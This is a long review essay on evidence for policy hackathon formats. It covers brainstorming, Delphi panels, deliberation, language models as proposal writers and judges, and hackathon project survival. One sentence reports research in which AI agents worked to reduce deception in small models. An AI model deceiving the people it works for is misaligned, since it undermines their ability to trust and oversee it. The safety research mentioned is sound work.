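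The evidence on quantity is strong because many experiments agree, although Diehl and Stroebe had only three groups of four in each condition of their first and fourth experiments. It is less clear how much this evidence matters for policy. "Offer free language classes" counts as one idea in such an experiment, and participants did not have to work out what the classes would cost or who would run them. Sutton and Hargadon (1996), in *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, object that these experiments measure only how efficiently people produce ideas and leave out why organisations hold the meetings. They studied a product design firm, where staff found the sessions invigorating and took the enthusiasm back to their own projects. This is a fair defence of meetings in a firm whose staff will carry out the ideas themselves, but a weaker one for a weekend event whose teams then disband.

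### Working alone first, then together

Few organisers would ban discussion altogether. Girotra and colleagues, whose best-of-many model appeared earlier, tested a compromise in an experiment with 44 students on a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania. All the students had some training in generating ideas. In groups of four, they invented products for students, either sports equipment or items for a dormitory room.

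Each student tried both arrangements. In one, the group talked for 30 minutes. In the other, students worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then spent 20 minutes in a group of four sharing them and adding more. In both, the group took another five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. The researchers varied the order and the product type so that neither practice nor an easier topic would favour one arrangement.

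The students produced 443 ideas. Girotra and colleagues had 41 business students rate the ideas' commercial value and 88 college students rate how likely they would be to buy each product, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Each idea got at least 20 ratings of commercial value and 44 of purchase likelihood, whereas most earlier studies had one or two research assistants rate the ideas.

| Measure | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
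|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group in 30 minutes | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average idea, business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average idea, purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Five best ideas produced, business value | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Five best ideas produced, purchase intent | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five ideas the group chose, business value | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Five ideas the group chose, purchase intent | 4.95 | 4.63 |

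The groups that started alone had about 2.4 times as many ideas, although the paper's text rounds this up to "about three times". Their average idea scored 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale, a gap that Girotra and colleagues estimate is equivalent to about 30 places in a ranking of 100 ideas. The gap for the best five ideas was about three times as large, as one would expect when some groups produce many more ideas.

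*Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarised a January 2008 working paper and reported that pure teams consistently produced both the very best and the very worst idea. It quoted Girotra as recommending such teams to anyone who wanted one great idea. The published 2010 paper reverses this finding. The best five ideas from groups whose members began by working alone were clearly better on both measures, and the same was true of the best three, four and six. The spread in quality, which the article had used to explain the teams' success, no longer differed significantly between the arrangements. The 2010 paper should replace the earlier version, though it does not report a separate comparison for the single best idea.

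Girotra and colleagues also tested the belief that people in a room improve each other's ideas. Three judges sorted every idea by type of product, use and benefit, and the researchers counted how many of these three categories each idea shared with the one just before it. Consecutive ideas were more alike in the groups that talked throughout. Building on the previous idea did not raise quality, and in one of the two analyses it lowered it. The students had similar training, so the experiment can't settle whether a lawyer improves an engineer's policy proposal.

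The experiment has no condition in which people worked alone for the whole half hour, so it can't show whether the 20 minutes of talk added anything. One of the older experiments on Diehl and Stroebe's list, by Rotter and Portugal, compared working alone, talking in a group, and doing both in either order. Groups that combined solitary work with discussion had more ideas than groups that only talked, but fewer than people who worked alone throughout. If an organiser wants only a long list of ideas, the meeting is counterproductive. The case for it has to rest on whether it helps people choose an idea and work on it afterwards.

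Hackathon organisers have already adopted some of these findings. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, notes that people tend to follow the direction of ideas they have already heard. It suggests that participants submit ideas individually before the event and share them at the start so that others can add more. This also saves time during the event, which matters when teams have only a weekend. The guide warns that ideas developed without guidance may have little to do with the event's purpose or be impossible to carry out in the time available.

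### Groups choose badly from their own ideas

The last rows of the table show that both kinds of group were poor at choosing among their own ideas. In the groups that started alone, the best five ideas scored 6.03 for business value, but the five they chose scored 4.63, slightly below their overall average of 4.79. On purchase intent, their choices scored 4.95, almost exactly their average. Groups that talked throughout also chose ideas that scored little better than their average. The scores come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that picking five ideas at random would have worked about as well.

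For groups whose members began by working alone, the correlation between the group's ranking and the judges' was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on the measure. For groups that talked throughout, it was 0.08 or 0.10, which Girotra and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Students who ranked their own ideas alone, before the group met, predicted the judges' ratings better than either kind of group did. So the groups that began alone lost most of their advantage in producing ideas when they had to choose among them. The ideas they chose were significantly better only on purchase intent.

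*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) tested whether the extra ideas from nominal groups, whose members work alone, lead to better choices. Some groups generated all their ideas before selecting any, and others did both at once. Nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, but neither they nor the talking groups chose better than chance.

One reason is that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, according to *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a review of this research. In later experiments, groups told to choose "creative" ideas picked ones that were more original and no less feasible, so a clear criterion helps. Discussion may also help. In a randomised experiment with 150 American undergraduates, people who worked alone and then met chose more good ideas than people who worked alone throughout, and they found the goal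 clearer and the task more engaging.

These results are a reason not to let each team at a policy event pick its favourite idea in the first hour and spend the rest of the weekend on it. A team could instead ask another team, or an outside official, which three of its ideas are worth developing. Neither Girotra and colleagues nor Rietzschel and colleagues tried this, but the people choosing would have no attachment to the ideas. A preference for feasible ideas might do less harm in policy than in product design, since an original plan that no ministry can carry out isn't worth much. It would still count against proposals that need a new law or agency, which a new technology may require.

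### Delphi panels against meetings and averages

Researchers can measure a group's judgement more exactly than its ideas, because they can ask questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted how often Delphi panels did better than other groups. Compared with "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers researchers average, Delphi panels did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

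These scores are less decisive than they look. In Rowe and Wright's (2001) study-by-study review in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, only five of the 12 wins over averaging were statistically significant, and two of those five may have used the same data. In five more, Delphi was ahead more often than not or by too little to rule out luck. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. In one of these, panels became more accurate over the rounds when predicting when something would happen, but not when predicting whether it would.

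Delphi's lead over meetings shrinks in a similar way. Two of the papers counted did not measure accuracy on questions with numerical answers, and without them Delphi leads by three to one, with two ties. A further study, by Brockhoff, had mixed results. Delphi panels beat discussion groups on almanac questions, which have answers in a reference book, but lost to them on forecasts. Rowe and Wright point out that the forecasts may simply have been harder, but most policy questions are more like forecasts than almanac questions. Counting wins also ignores their size, and Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the gains may not always justify the time and expense.

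The experiments are better evidence on how to run a panel than on whether to have one. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three ways of asking people to revise their forecasts. One group answered again with no new information, another saw the group's averages, and a third saw other people's reasons without any averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, while the other groups' changes did not reliably bring them closer. This supports the earlier arithmetic, in which feedback helps only if the people who are far off move more than those who are nearly right.

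Subject knowledge also matters. Jolson and Rossow asked staff of a computing company and naval personnel to estimate facts both inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate about their own fields and less accurate about the others. A panel on AI that includes many eminent people from neighbouring subjects could also become less accurate over the rounds on questions such as the cost of running a data centre.

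Rowe and Wright think that most laboratory tests underrate the Delphi method. Researchers usually recruited students, asked them for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, and gave them averages without reasons. Rowe and Wright compare this to using a Pekinese to test whether dogs are faster than cats. But the meetings in these experiments were poor copies of real ones, which bring together people who care about the outcome and know whose opinion to trust, so the tests may have been unfair to both methods. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, adds that there were few validation studies and that many left out the conditions under which they were run.

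Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, ran one of the larger comparisons. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

The first method was an ordinary meeting. In the second, which Graefe and Armstrong call "nominal groups", people made their own estimates, talked, and then made final estimates alone. The nominal groups in the brainstorming experiments, by contrast, did not talk. The third method was a two-round Delphi panel on computers, with comments. The last was a prediction market, in which people buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the right answer, and the final price is the group's estimate.

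Delphi panels were off by 5.62 percentage points on average, the groups that estimated, talked and estimated again by 5.92, prediction markets by 7.07 and ordinary meetings by 7.21. The differences were not statistically significant overall. Delphi beat meetings on two of the ten questions and never did significantly worse. Markets lost to meetings on three and never beat them. Eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, had submitted their expectations before the experiment, and none thought meetings would outperform any structured method.

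All three structured methods improved on the members' first estimates, but only Delphi was significantly more accurate than a simple average of those estimates. A ministry that needs a numerical estimate could therefore get most of the benefit by emailing a dozen informed people separately and averaging their answers. Delphi adds a little accuracy and, if the organiser asks for reasons, a record of the arguments.

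Participants were less enthusiastic about anonymity than the researchers were, and gave the highest ratings for cooperation and satisfaction to the methods that let them talk. Delphi panellists reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their group's results. Graefe and Armstrong note that no evidence links satisfaction to accuracy. Satisfaction still matters to an official who needs participants to defend the result afterwards. Estimating, talking and estimating again may therefore be the best compromise, since it was the most popular method and nearly as accurate as Delphi.

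### What deliberation changes

Deliberation may increase what people know, change their minds, and improve the policy they end up with, but evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

There is good evidence that people learn from group discussion. In 2006, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer arranged online sessions in which twelve members of the US Congress discussed immigration with small groups of their constituents. They randomly assigned constituents to a session, the reading material alone, or nothing. People who took part in a session learned more, mostly because the discussion gave them a reason to pay attention to the issue outside the session. A one-day event that announces its topic in advance might therefore teach people more than its length suggests.

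Discussion also changes opinions, but how much depends on the issue. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, ran an experiment within a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. They randomised whether each participant first discussed expanding the local airport or sharing tax revenue between towns, and surveyed everyone between the two discussions. Discussion moved opinions a good deal on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only slightly on the airport, which was already a local controversy. Many AI rules are probably more like revenue sharing. If so, a deliberative poll on how to audit hiring software would shift opinions a lot, and the shift would depend heavily on the briefing, since participants would know little else about the subject.

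A larger event, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. A comparison group answered the same surveys without attending. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported that the participants' policy views became much less polarised, and that Democrats and Republicans came to dislike each other less. The comparison group rules out the possibility that the news changed everyone's views, but it is weaker protection than random assignment, because people willing to give up a weekend to discuss politics may be more open to persuasion than others.

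None of these experiments tested whether deliberation leads to better policy. Participants responded to proposals written by others, and there was no independent measure of which were best. Someone who learns the facts about revenue sharing and then supports it has a more informed opinion, but the scheme is no better designed. Defenders of deliberation can reasonably say that informed opinions are worth more than uninformed ones, and for questions of value that may be the only improvement anyone could ask for. To test whether deliberation improves the design of policy, researchers would need a randomly chosen group and a comparison group of officials or experts to draft recommendations, and judges who don't know which group wrote which.

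### Experiments with the time limit

There is very little evidence on how proposals improve with time, which is what an official choosing between a weekend and two months would most like to know. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas by the tenth to twelfth minute of a 15-minute session, and people working alone reached that point even sooner. A longer session would probably have added few ideas. But checking whether ideas are legal or affordable takes much longer than coming up with them.

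*A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups*, a thesis, describes a direct test in which groups solved a logic puzzle under three levels of time pressure. The quality of their answers differed significantly between the levels, but not along the predicted curve, and the rate at which they worked did not differ significantly. At every level, the groups did worse than the best of the same number of people working alone, which would also have given the organiser reason to ask for less discussion. This is a hard test for groups, because a logic puzzle has a right answer that one person can find.

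A team's history also affects its performance. *Time Matters in Team Performance* (2003) compared teams that met every week for changing tasks with teams that met only once. Weekly teams that began as strangers became as fast as teams whose members already knew each other. One-off teams stayed slower, and their work tended to be worse. Most hackathon teams are one-off teams, so they spend part of a short event learning to work together. An organiser could recruit existing teams, though this would probably reduce the mixing of backgrounds that many events advertise.

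The same experiment found signs of "entrainment", in which a team gets used to the pace of its early deadlines. If this holds for policy teams, a team that starts with a rushed one-hour exercise might not benefit from then having two weeks for its proposal.

Economic research on prize contests has the same gap. *Contests with endogenous deadlines* calls the literature on how long a contest should last "very scarce", because most models either leave time out or take the deadline as given. The designer has to weigh a better entry against an earlier one, and the right deadline depends on how much is lost with each month of delay.

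A useful experiment would separate the hours a team works from the number of days over which it spreads them, since people usually mix up the two. One hackathon team could work for 20 hours in a weekend, and another could spread the same 20 hours over four weeks, which would give it time to phone an inspector and wait two days for an answer. If the second team did better, the organiser would learn that spreading out the work helps, and could lengthen the event without asking volunteers for more of their time.

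### Nobody seems to have randomised the format

No experiment in the literature on brainstorming, Delphi panels, innovation contests and hackathons appears to randomly assign people to one of the five formats and then have judges compare their policy proposals. The closest experiments keep the format fixed and change a detail.

In *Cash or Non-Cash* (2024), 221 people took part online over 40 days and submitted 208 usable ideas for reducing water consumption, a problem that an environment ministry could pose. The experiment varied the choice of rewards, and 93 outside raters scored the ideas for quality. In a field experiment with 1,237 employees at a medical organisation, staff proposed improvements and colleagues evaluated the 118 proposals. A personal reward for the best submissions attracted more participants without changing the quality of the proposals. On the best-of-many model, this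 is encouraging for organisers who pay prizes.

In Mexico, researchers randomised the prizes of a weekend-long contest to build software that would help small medical providers share equipment. The contest was effectively a hackathon, so it shows that experiments at such events are practical. *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments* describes field experiments on whether entrants should see each other's submissions, with eight contests, 665 entries and 11,380 quality ratings. Policy sprints would be easier to randomise than most of these contests. An organiser with 60 accepted authors could give half of them two weeks and the other half eight weeks, or have half write alone before meeting their editor, and then send all the memos to the same judges without names or dates.

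Without a trial that compares the formats directly, any claim that one produces better policy than another rests on experiments on parts of the formats and assumptions about how the parts fit together. Dozens of these experiments test whether people should list ideas before talking, a handful test how groups choose, and almost none test what difference a longer deadline makes.

### Questions without an answer key

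Researchers can check a group's estimate of how many Americans were over 65, but they can't check in the same way whether the government should license AI developers, because people who agree on all the facts may still weigh safety, cost and freedom differently. In the Delphi experiments, "better" means closer to the truth, and in the brainstorming experiments it means more ideas or higher marks from raters. For product ideas, the raters were at least the kind of people who might buy the product. There is no such obvious panel for policy. A rule on facial recognition, for example, affects shoppers, police officers and people the police wrongly arrest, and each group would mark it differently.

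Green and colleagues count it as an advantage that Delphi works without a known outcome, whereas a prediction market needs one to pay its traders. This makes Delphi more widely usable, but it also means that nobody finds out when the panel is wrong. They describe a Delphi study of economic growth in which most panellists thought that support for higher education was good for growth and a small minority thought it was bad. In their view, the organisers should have consulted the research instead of asking the panel. They add that a panel can't produce good forecasts of things its individual members can't forecast, such as the outcomes of negotiations and conflicts. Many policy questions are of this kind, because the effect of a rule depends on how companies, courts and other governments respond to it.

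Graefe and Armstrong expect ordinary meetings to do worse on real decisions than in the laboratory, because the student groups had no bosses, no conflicting values and little private knowledge to share. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. One could equally argue that meetings do better on real decisions, because people who disagree about values need to hear each other out, which taking the median of their answers doesn't allow.

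An organiser can avoid some of the difficulty by splitting the question. Suppose a government is considering a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents within three days. A Delphi panel or an average of separate estimates is a reasonable way to predict how many companies could meet that deadline and how many reports the regulator would receive in the first year, because these are factual questions whose answers can be checked later. Whether small firms should be exempt is partly a question of fairness, on which no panel can be more accurate than another. For ideas about how else the government might learn about accidents, the experiments suggest that people should write down their own before the group discusses any.

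## Experiments with language models as proposers, judges and mediators

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a hundred policy proposals in an hour, so a hackathon organiser no longer needs thirty teams to get thirty entries. The extra entries help only if some are good, they differ from each other, and somebody can pick out the best. Researchers have tested whether models can write proposals, judge them, and mediate by drafting statements for a group.

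### Models that write proposals

Few studies have tested language models on policy itself. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a Chinese journal on social security, removed the policy recommendations, and gave the rest of each paper to two models with instructions to propose actionable policies. Experts then compared the models' recommendations with the published ones, using no preset scoring sheet, a method borrowed from tests of models as medical diagnosticians.

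The models did well at systematic policy design but badly at balancing different groups' interests, dealing with complicated social conditions and controlling risk to public budgets. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every dimension. Ke and colleagues see this as a sign that local training helps. But DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons step by step before answering, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

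Ke and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are too few to settle much, and newer models have long since replaced the two they tested. Ke and colleagues also excluded papers with thin or vague recommendations, so the models were compared with better human proposals than the journal usually prints. But the models had the advantage of receiving the researchers' finished analysis of the problem, which a hackathon team would have to work out for itself.

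The most closely related evidence from a larger study concerns research ideas, which, like policy proposals, can't be checked against a known answer when they are written. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published by the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with more than 11,000 papers by human researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

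The models' ideas were much more alike than the human ones. Zhong and colleagues split each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. They counted how many parts it shared with the most similar ideas from the same source, giving more weight to parts that human papers rarely share. A score of 100 means the ideas had nothing in common with the ideas most similar to them.

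| Source of the ideas | Machine learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 85.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, no topic given | 34.9 | 42.7 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, topics assigned and earlier proposals visible | 71.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, no topic given | 16.9 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
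| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, topics assigned and earlier proposals visible | 53.3 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 63.3 |

Asking one model the same broad question a hundred times produces many near-duplicates, which add little when the aim is to find the best of many proposals. Assigning each run its own topic made the proposals much more varied. Giving these two models a list of the most crowded research directions did not help, and in most areas the proposals became slightly more alike. For a policy sprint, this suggests that a person should first write down thirty different angles on a problem and then ask the model for a proposal on each.

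Zhong and colleagues also had experts review the models' proposals and the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The models came closest to the human work on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The benchmark may reward following the crowd, since a model scores well by proposing what human researchers went on to do. The expert review partly eases this concern, because the proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst marks. But the comparison included only human ideas that led to published papers, not those that researchers abandoned. Several of the models were also small and cheap, and stronger ones might do better.

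The procedure around a model also affects its ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of model-written ideas. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked seventh on its own and second when it ran inside AI-Researcher, a program that takes a model through several steps of reasoning and revision. The difference in ratings implies that DeepSeek V3.2 with AI-Researcher would win about 73% of comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 alone. All the other programs of this kind made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. The comparisons included no human ideas, so they can't show whether models beat people.

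### Models that judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

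When one researcher preferred a proposal, the others who read it initially agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement with people outside the conversation was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and 83% when the scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, though that last figure comes from fewer than twenty pairs. Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

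The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could shift a score by about ten points either way, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning time and 60% with the maximum, which suggests that more computing might help.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A policy organiser could copy both remedies by showing the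 model each pair in both orders and hiding the call for proposals.

Each label in this test records which proposal one researcher preferred after a short read and a talk with a colleague, not which project would have produced the better result. If the researchers shared a preference, such as one for a technique that later failed, a model with the same preference would score well, and a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing. On the web forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

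Baig and colleagues chose this measure because there is often no way to find out which safety project would have been best. They also argue that a model that predicts expert opinion could stand in for experts' feedback in everyday research. That use is reasonable, and the low scores are good evidence that models could not yet fill that role for these ten researchers. The scores are weaker evidence that the models' judgement was bad. Even a score below chance may be bad luck on a small test, or the model may consistently favour some feature that the researchers dislike, which would leave open whether the model or the researchers are right.

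Results differ when researchers can test the proposals. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce faults such as deception in small models, with automatic tests to measure their progress. The best method the agents found outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Policy proposals almost never come with such tests, and a government may wait years to learn whether a licensing scheme worked.

Policy judges also need to spot plans that sound good but can't be carried out, and models seem weak at this. Chen and colleagues compared the judgments of 14 models with their computer scientists' votes. On overall quality, the best model matched the votes 72.56% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit for ties, and most scored below 70%. The gap between models and human voters was clearest on feasibility. Human judges found feasibility hard too, and two experts who compared the same pair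 of ideas agreed on it only 53.8% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five criteria.

### Models that draft for a group

The best-known experiment on mediation tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a public question. One model drafted several possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the statement with the most predicted support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

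Participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediator was a randomly chosen participant, so a trained facilitator might have done better. The experiment also measured whether people endorsed a statement, not whether it was good policy. "Schools should use AI responsibly and keep teachers involved" would win wide support in most groups but would not help a minister decide what to fund.

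Later critics have focused on what such a statement represents. Revel and Pénigaud point out that these systems choose between statements partly by predicting people's votes, so the "group view" includes a forecast that the group may never have checked. They also argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. A poll, a vote and a model-written summary each produce a different picture of the same people, and someone has to justify the choice of method. They think the systems can help reveal agreement that people had not noticed, but they warn against making the statements binding or letting politicians use them to justify decisions they have already made.

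Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more enthusiastic. The need for trained facilitators and venues limits a citizens' assembly to between 50 and 200 people, whereas a model can summarise and translate contributions from tens of thousands at little extra cost per person. But Enríquez and colleagues want models kept away from formal decisions, and note that model-written summaries often under-represent minority views. Suppose a thousand people comment on AI in hiring, and twenty of them are blind applicants who can't use the software with a screen reader. A summary of the main themes could easily omit their complaint, the most useful one submitted. Any government that uses AI to summarise public submissions, as Canada did, runs this risk.

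Groups can also use a model to test rules as they draft them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, studied experts writing rules for how a model should behave, rather than laws. The researchers first spent 15 weeks observing workshops in which nine mental health specialists drafted such rules for OpenAI. The specialists wanted a quicker way to see what their rules would do, so the researchers built an editor in which a group writes rules together while each member privately tries them out on a model, for instance by typing in a message from a distressed user.

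Researchers tested an editor for drafting a language model's rules with 22 specialists in mental health and law, working in eight groups. Compared with a baseline tool, the editor led to more rules that were new relative to existing documents such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. Some of the new rules set out when the model should refer a user to a human expert, and others told it to ask for essential information early in a conversation. Novelty doesn't show that a rule is good, and 22 people are a small sample. The editor is useful because drafters can try a rule immediately, see where it fails and fix it. A ministry can't test a liability law this way, but it could give a model a draft reporting rule and fifty invented incidents to see which ones the wording misses.

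Drafting tools can also make teams less careful. Ke and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often relied on AI uncritically for policy analysis and crisis management. A team that accepts every suggestion from a model may have received only good ones, or it may have stopped checking them. An organiser could find out which by inserting a few plainly wrong suggestions, such as a duty that contradicts existing law, and counting how many the team rejects.

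### Judging as the scarce step

Language models can now write policy proposals faster than people can judge them. Each researcher in the *TASTE* experiment spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion. At that rate, four readers would need about 67 hours in total to assess the hundred proposals that a model can write in an hour.

Handing the reading to a language model saves time but loses much of the benefit. In the best-of-many model, if quality and scores both follow a bell curve with correlation r, a judge puts a random pair in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore has an r of about 0.31, and one that is right 77% of the time has an r of about 0.75. The weaker judge's pick from a thousand ideas is on average 1.00 standard deviations better than the mean idea, while the stronger judge's pick from only ten is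 1.15 better. Both values of r are probably too high, because this calculation treats the experts' opinions as the truth and the pairs in the test were easier than random ones.

Generating good proposals is still an unsolved problem too. The reviews of research ideas suggest that model-written plans look polished but are less likely to work than people's. If so, adding more of them makes the judges' job harder. Filtering by presentation would be the worst response, since presentation is where the models come closest to people.

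Models may still help human judges without replacing them. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions to see why they disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Software that summarised each proposal, flagged unclear passages and listed earlier attempts could reduce these problems, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from different views on how much importance, practicality and novelty should count. For those, the organiser still needs judges who know the subject and have more than six minutes.

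## What became of hackathon and sprint projects

Experiments on group ideas usually end when judges score the ideas, before anyone has tried to use them. To learn what happens next, researchers have to follow real projects. This is easiest with software, because many hackathon teams keep their code on GitHub, a website that records and dates every change to a project. Several large studies have followed hackathon software in this way. Policy proposals leave no such record, and the evidence on policy hackathons and sprints consists mostly of surveys and organisers' own claims.

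### How long hackathon software lasts

Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin checked all 11,889 projects with code on GitHub from American events in 2018 and 2019 linked to Major League Hacking, a student hackathon league. Only 7% showed any activity six months after the event. Teams made 77% of their changes within the first week, and the average project had changes on only about three dates. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021) summarises the study and answers "probably not" to the question in its title.

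Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, studied 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons held in April and May 2018 and checked the code again six months later. After the event, 35.3% of the teams changed their code at least once. By the sixth day only 17.1% of the projects were still active, and after five months 3.55% were, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as "about 5%".

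These figures could be too high, because researchers can follow only the teams that put their code online, and the others were probably less serious about continuing. Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 193,353 projects from Devpost, a website where hackathon teams post their work, for *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*. About half had a link to GitHub, and more than a fifth of those links no longer worked. The figures could also be too low. Nolte and colleagues point out that a team may move its work elsewhere or start again with the same idea, and their count would miss both.

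The figures also don't show that hackathons cause people to abandon their projects. People abandon programs they start on an ordinary weekend too, and without a comparison of the two, it is unclear whether hackathon projects are abandoned sooner. Many participants came to try out a new tool or meet people and never meant to continue their work.

Code written at hackathons can also end up in other projects. In *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, Imam, Dey and colleagues (2021) identified 581,579 code files that teams had written during events, from 22,183 projects. Of those files, 167,781 (28.8%) later appeared unchanged in other projects, a share the abstract rounds up to "approximately a third". The researchers later repeated the count in lines of code and got 29%.

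Just over 40% of the projects had at least one file reused, well above the 7% survival rate, but most of the reuse was modest. Of the reused files, 58% went only into small projects, with one or two developers and hardly any followers, and 9% reached large ones. Imam and colleagues report that 1.37 million projects reused hackathon files, but 91% of the reused files went into only one project each. The remaining files, about 15,000, must account for more than 1.2 million of those projects. Files that common are probably generic components that many programs need rather than new ideas.

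For policy, whether people reuse a project's ideas matters more than whether they reuse its code. In a follow-up survey, about a third of the participants whose code had spread remembered reusing the project's idea, as did a slightly smaller share of the others. Less than 3% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who cared most about their project were probably the most likely to reply.

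### Which projects kept going

Nolte and colleagues found that teams were more likely to keep working in the first six days after a hackathon if their project combined many technologies, if they had started the code before the event, or if they had won a prize at a large event that awarded few. Starting the code early roughly doubled the odds. None of these factors was linked to survival after the first week.

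Projects lasted longer when teammates had different skills, when those skills fitted the project, and when the team wanted to find users, raise money or start a company. Plans to finish the prototype or add features made no difference, although nearly three quarters of the teams with plans wanted to add features. Teams that worked hardest in the first week tended to stop sooner. Nolte and colleagues suspect these teams were polishing a prototype when they should have been looking for someone to take it on.

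These links are weaker than they first appear. Nolte and colleagues write that projects by teams with diverse skills were "71% less likely to be discontinued". That figure compares a team scoring 0 on their diversity scale with a team scoring 1, but no team scored above 0.8. If one team scored one standard deviation higher than another, which is an ordinary difference, its rate of abandonment would be about 20% lower. The researchers also tested their model of the first six days on 99 projects it had not seen, and it predicted 76 correctly. Guessing that every team would stop would have been correct for 74.

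A team may work for another week because it won a prize, or judges may pick teams that would have done that work anyway. Either way, winning is a poor predictor of whether a project will still exist in six months.

### Which projects were creative

Falk and colleagues used their much larger collection of 193,353 projects to study creativity. They counted a project as creative if it had won a prize, included data files and combined software packages that programmers rarely use together. Of the 10,363 projects with usable code, 619 met this definition.

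Creative projects were more common at smaller hackathons, in larger teams (especially those with four or five members), and in teams whose members had fewer different interests. The finding about interests doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that diverse skills help a project last. A lawyer, a nurse and a programmer who all care about hospital records have different skills and a shared interest, which may be a good combination for a policy team too.

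Falk and colleagues also conclude that strong competition for prizes encourages creativity, but they describe their measure of competition as the number of prizes divided by the number of teams, so a high score would mean less competition. If so, the result arises because more projects win when organisers give more prizes, and winning is part of the definition of a creative project. That definition also explains why past winners did so well. The advice to hold events of 60 to 80 people is also shaky, because it rests on most of the creative projects coming from events of that size, and such events may simply be common.

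The most useful result for policy events is that hackathon judges often disagreed. Two people who had organised and judged hackathons each rated 30 projects for novelty and usefulness. Falk and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. With ratings grouped as low or high, kappa was 0.53 for usefulness but only 0.18 for novelty. On the full five-point scale, it was 0.12 for usefulness and 0.04 for novelty.

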